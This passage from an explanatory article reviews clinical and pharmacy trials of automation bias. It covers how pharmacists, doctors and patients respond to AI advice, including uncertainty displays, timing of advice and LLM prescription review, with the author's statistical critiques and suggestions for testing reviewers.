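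These were first reactions to a hypothetical problem. Several participants said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time, but a single session with four questions couldn't test whether they would.

Bickmore and colleagues also varied whether the assistant repeated the question back correctly or garbled it. People said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The evidence is weak, because the reported test result corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.08, not the 0.04 in the paper. But the effect is plausible, and it would matter more now because today's models restate a patient's situation fluently, and a patient could easily mistake a good summary of the question for a sign that the answer is right.

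### Pharmacists and pill images

Pharmacists should be harder to mislead than patients, since they know more and checking is part of their job. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested 30 pharmacists in an online University of Michigan trial. Their task was a routine one: comparing a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug, then accepting or rejecting the bottle. The AI recognised images and was not a language model, so the results are about how pharmacists respond to advice, not how well AI answers drug questions.

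Each pharmacist made 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. Fifteen saw only whether the AI judged the pills to match in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a chart of 50 predictions from the AI, which were more spread out when it was less confident. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| The AI's advice | Checks per pharmacist | Without uncertainty chart | With uncertainty chart |
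|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct bottle | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong drug | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct bottle (bad advice) | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong drug (bad advice) | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

When working without AI, the pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correct bottles and rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs, for an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

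Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to approve a wrong drug, because 83.3% of decisions were correct with uncertainty shown and 76.7% without it. But each figure comes from 15 pharmacists judging two such cases each, so the difference is 25 correct decisions out of 30 against 23. Two decisions could easily go the other way in a repeat of the trial. If the decisions are treated as independent, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 27. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take roughly 560 such decisions in each group.

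The evidence is stronger for cases where the AI correctly advised rejecting a wrong drug, because each group made 330 of those decisions. The pharmacists with the chart followed this advice more often. They also rejected more correct bottles that the AI had advised accepting, so the chart seems to have made them more cautious in general.

Per 100 checks, the chart stopped about 1.1 wrong drugs from getting through and caused about 2.3 extra rejections of correct bottles. On those figures, the added caution is worthwhile if dispensing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as needlessly rechecking a correct one, which it surely is.

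In a real pharmacy, though, far fewer than 24% of bottles contain the wrong drug. Suppose 15 in 1,000 do, the AI's advice is always right, and pharmacists respond as they did in the trial. For every 1,000 bottles, the chart would stop about 0.6 wrong drugs and cause about 50 needless rechecks, so a wrong drug would have to be about 80 times as bad as a recheck for the chart to be worthwhile. That may well be true of methotrexate but is less obvious for an antacid. The real number of rechecks would probably be lower, because the researchers chose images that reduced the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%, and a more accurate system would show uncertainty less often.

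The pharmacists with the chart also decided faster when the AI wrongly approved a drug, taking 5.8 seconds compared with 7.7 seconds for the others. The group with the chart was about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the same pharmacists' eye movements through their webcams. The chart slightly lengthened the time they spent looking at the pills, from a median of 0.80 seconds to 0.92. Wrong advice had a larger effect, with pharmacists looking for 1.30 seconds when the AI was wrong and 0.81 when it was right.

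This could mean that pharmacists noticed something was wrong and looked again. But the errors were the AI's own, and the pills it confuses probably look alike to people too, so the images themselves may have taken longer to check.

The order in which the pharmacists looked at things is less reassuring. Without AI, they looked last at the photograph of the pills in 66% of checks. With the uncertainty chart, they looked last at the photograph in only 24% of checks and at the chart in 51%. Many of them may have been using the AI's confidence to make their final decision, which fails when the AI is confident but wrong.

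### Advice before or after the decision

Having reviewers decide before they see a system's advice is meant to keep them from leaning on it, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when AI advice came after their own judgment. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, and those who had already committed to a reading rarely changed it.

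In their own experiment, 50 pharmacists did the pill-checking task. In one round, they could see the AI's assessment from the start. In another, they saw it only if their decision conflicted with it, and were then asked to confirm or change the decision. After every check, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

Trust fell most, by about 18 points, when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a bottle. It fell by 16 points when the same kind of bad advice had been visible all along. This difference may not be reliable, because it is small and the numbers of observations in the paper's results table don't match the design of the experiment.

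The study showed much more clearly that trust in the AI is easier to lose than to gain. A wrong prediction lowered trust by 16 points on average and a right one raised it by 3, so the AI had to be right about five times to make up for one mistake. A system that keeps interrupting pharmacists with false alarms could quickly lose their trust, and they might then dismiss a valid warning. But the study measured trust, not the number of wrong drugs caught, so it can't show when a reviewer should see the advice.

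### Prescription review with a language model

Researchers have only recently tested language models in such trials, and the results so far depend heavily on how good the model is. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 real prescriptions. One reviewed each prescription unaided, and the other had alerts from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model that was given the relevant sections of each drug's package insert. Senior pharmacists, who saw none of these results, had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

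Working alone, the junior pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 (55%). With the model, they caught 61 (98%) and took 1.1 minutes per prescription instead of 2.3. The number of wrong doses they caught rose from 5 of 11 to all 11.

These impressive figures come mostly from the model. On its own, it flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, along with 15 that the senior pharmacists considered appropriate. The junior pharmacists missed only one error, when they overrode a correct alert. They helped mainly by dismissing 10 of the 15 false alarms.

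The junior pharmacists accepted the other five false alarms, a third of the model's wrong advice. That figure may overstate their errors, because when the senior pharmacists reviewed the disputed prescriptions again, this time without blinding, they decided that three of those five alerts had been right. By that count, the junior pharmacists accepted only 2 of 12 false alarms.

Because the model missed no errors, the trial could not test what pharmacists do when a prescription contains an error and no alert appears. This case is more dangerous because a pharmacist who has just seen a run of accurate alerts may barely read a prescription without one. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend regular audits of prescriptions without alerts. The trial also included no confirmed drug interactions or contraindications among its 213 prescriptions, and eight of the model's ten remaining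 false statements were about interactions. The trial therefore provides good evidence about wrong indications, moderately good evidence about doses, and no evidence about whether the pharmacist and model together would catch a dangerous drug combination.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common inappropriate prescriptions are. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate and about 80% of the alerts were right. If only 5% were inappropriate, about 35% of the same model's alerts would be right, and pharmacists would have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real problem.

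*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in Singapore. The researchers wrote 40 complex hospital cases containing 91 medication problems, such as interactions, contraindicated drugs and wrong doses. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found only about half of the problems when tested alone. The pharmacists identified 46% of the problems by themselves and 61% with the model. The differences between the pharmacists, the model and the two together were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), so the improvement could be due to chance.

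The model seemed to help most with problems that could cause serious harm. Pharmacists caught 66% of these with the model, about one and a half times as many as without it. The pharmacist and the model together still missed a third of the serious problems.

Dosing was the exception, as the pharmacists recognised 52% of inappropriate dosing regimens alone but only 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model was trained on general text, not current dosing guidelines. They compare the result with research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. With six pharmacists, a fall of nine percentage points may well be noise. If the fall is real, it affects the kind of question for which people most need a second check, and the obvious remedy to try is giving the model the package inserts, as the Shanghai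 hospital did.

### Automation bias in doctors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists first described it among pilots, and it has been a problem with medicines for years. According to *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, one study found that wrong alerts in electronic prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors. In another, clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners in 10% of the cases.

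*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

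The pharmacists in the Michigan trial did much better, making the correct decision about 80% of the time despite bad advice. They could check the AI by comparing two photographs, whereas a radiologist has no reference image that gives the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check, which is consistent with this difference. Drug questions vary in how easily the answers can be checked. A pharmacist can confirm a weekly methotrexate schedule on the label in a minute, but needs much longer to check a model's reasoning about five interacting medicines in a patient with failing kidneys.

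Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by a language model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases.

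AI-Rx, a newsletter, reports that those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who had error-free suggestions. If these scores average all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

AI-Rx attributes the lower score to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores. Doctors with flawed advice might have done no worse than doctors with none. However, the review of medical education also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

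Fluent text might make automation bias worse, since a wrong diagnosis with a page of good reasoning looks more convincing than a wrong number on a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly.

### Ratings from other models

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. The researchers gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is wrong, and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. For each rating, the researchers averaged the judgments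 of three language models from different families.

The doctors who saw the ratings scored significantly higher. This is probably the best evidence so far that a signal of doubt can help professionals who use a language model. Unlike the word shading and the step diagram, the rating did not come from the model that wrote the answer, so a gap in ChatGPT's knowledge would not automatically produce a false green light. The rating also applied to a particular case, so it showed the doctors where to look.

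The trial probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot a mistake inserted into a sound recommendation fairly easily. Models are more likely to share a natural error, because they learned from much of the same text. If all three raters had learned the same outdated dose as the model they were rating, the light would be green. The doctors also saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

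Few trials have looked for automation bias in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in January 2026, tested PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients for a visit to a specialist. The researchers could not tell doctors' notes with PreA from those without it on history-taking, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

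That is encouraging, but the notes could also be similar because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed. To detect automation bias, researchers would need to look at cases in which the chatbot was wrong and count how many of its errors reached the notes.

### Wording for patients and tests for reviewers

The experiments suggest that a model should express doubt to patients in the first person, within the sentence the doubt applies to. "I'm not sure this dose is right for you, because I don't have your kidney results" is more likely to work than a percentage beside the answer. The model should then immediately refer the patient to a professional, since even the stock disclaimer of 2021 made people more willing to contact one. Using expressions of doubt only for doubtful answers should help prevent the warning fatigue that participants described.

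The answer should also make checking easier without seeming to do it for the reader. For methotrexate, it could ask the patient to read the schedule on the pharmacy label, which takes seconds, and stop if the label differs from the answer. None of these experiments tested this kind of instruction, but it would be easy to try.

Professional review catches only some errors. A physician who approves every prescription before release, as in the first stage of Utah's pilots, could in principle stop all the dangerous ones. But if the physician misses wrong approvals about as often as the pharmacists in the Michigan trial did, about two in ten of those errors will get through. That estimate rests on 60 decisions about pill images, so the true figure could be much better or worse. A service should therefore measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

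Auditing real prescriptions is a slow way to find out whether reviewers still check the ones the model doesn't flag. In the Shanghai trial, the model caught all 62 errors, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, if 1,000 prescriptions contained 50 errors, it would miss about three, and these would be among more than 850 prescriptions without an alert. Rechecking a random tenth of those prescriptions would find 0.3 errors on average, so most audits would find nothing even if reviewers had stopped reading prescriptions without alerts.

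A hospital can get an answer sooner by planting errors and switching off the alert for some of them. Suppose it adds 40 wrong doses to a month's test prescriptions, 20 with an alert and 20 without. If its pharmacists catch 19 of the flagged errors but only 11 of the others, they are relying on the model's alerts to find errors. The hospital could then have them review some prescriptions before seeing any alerts, and repeat the test to see whether that helps.
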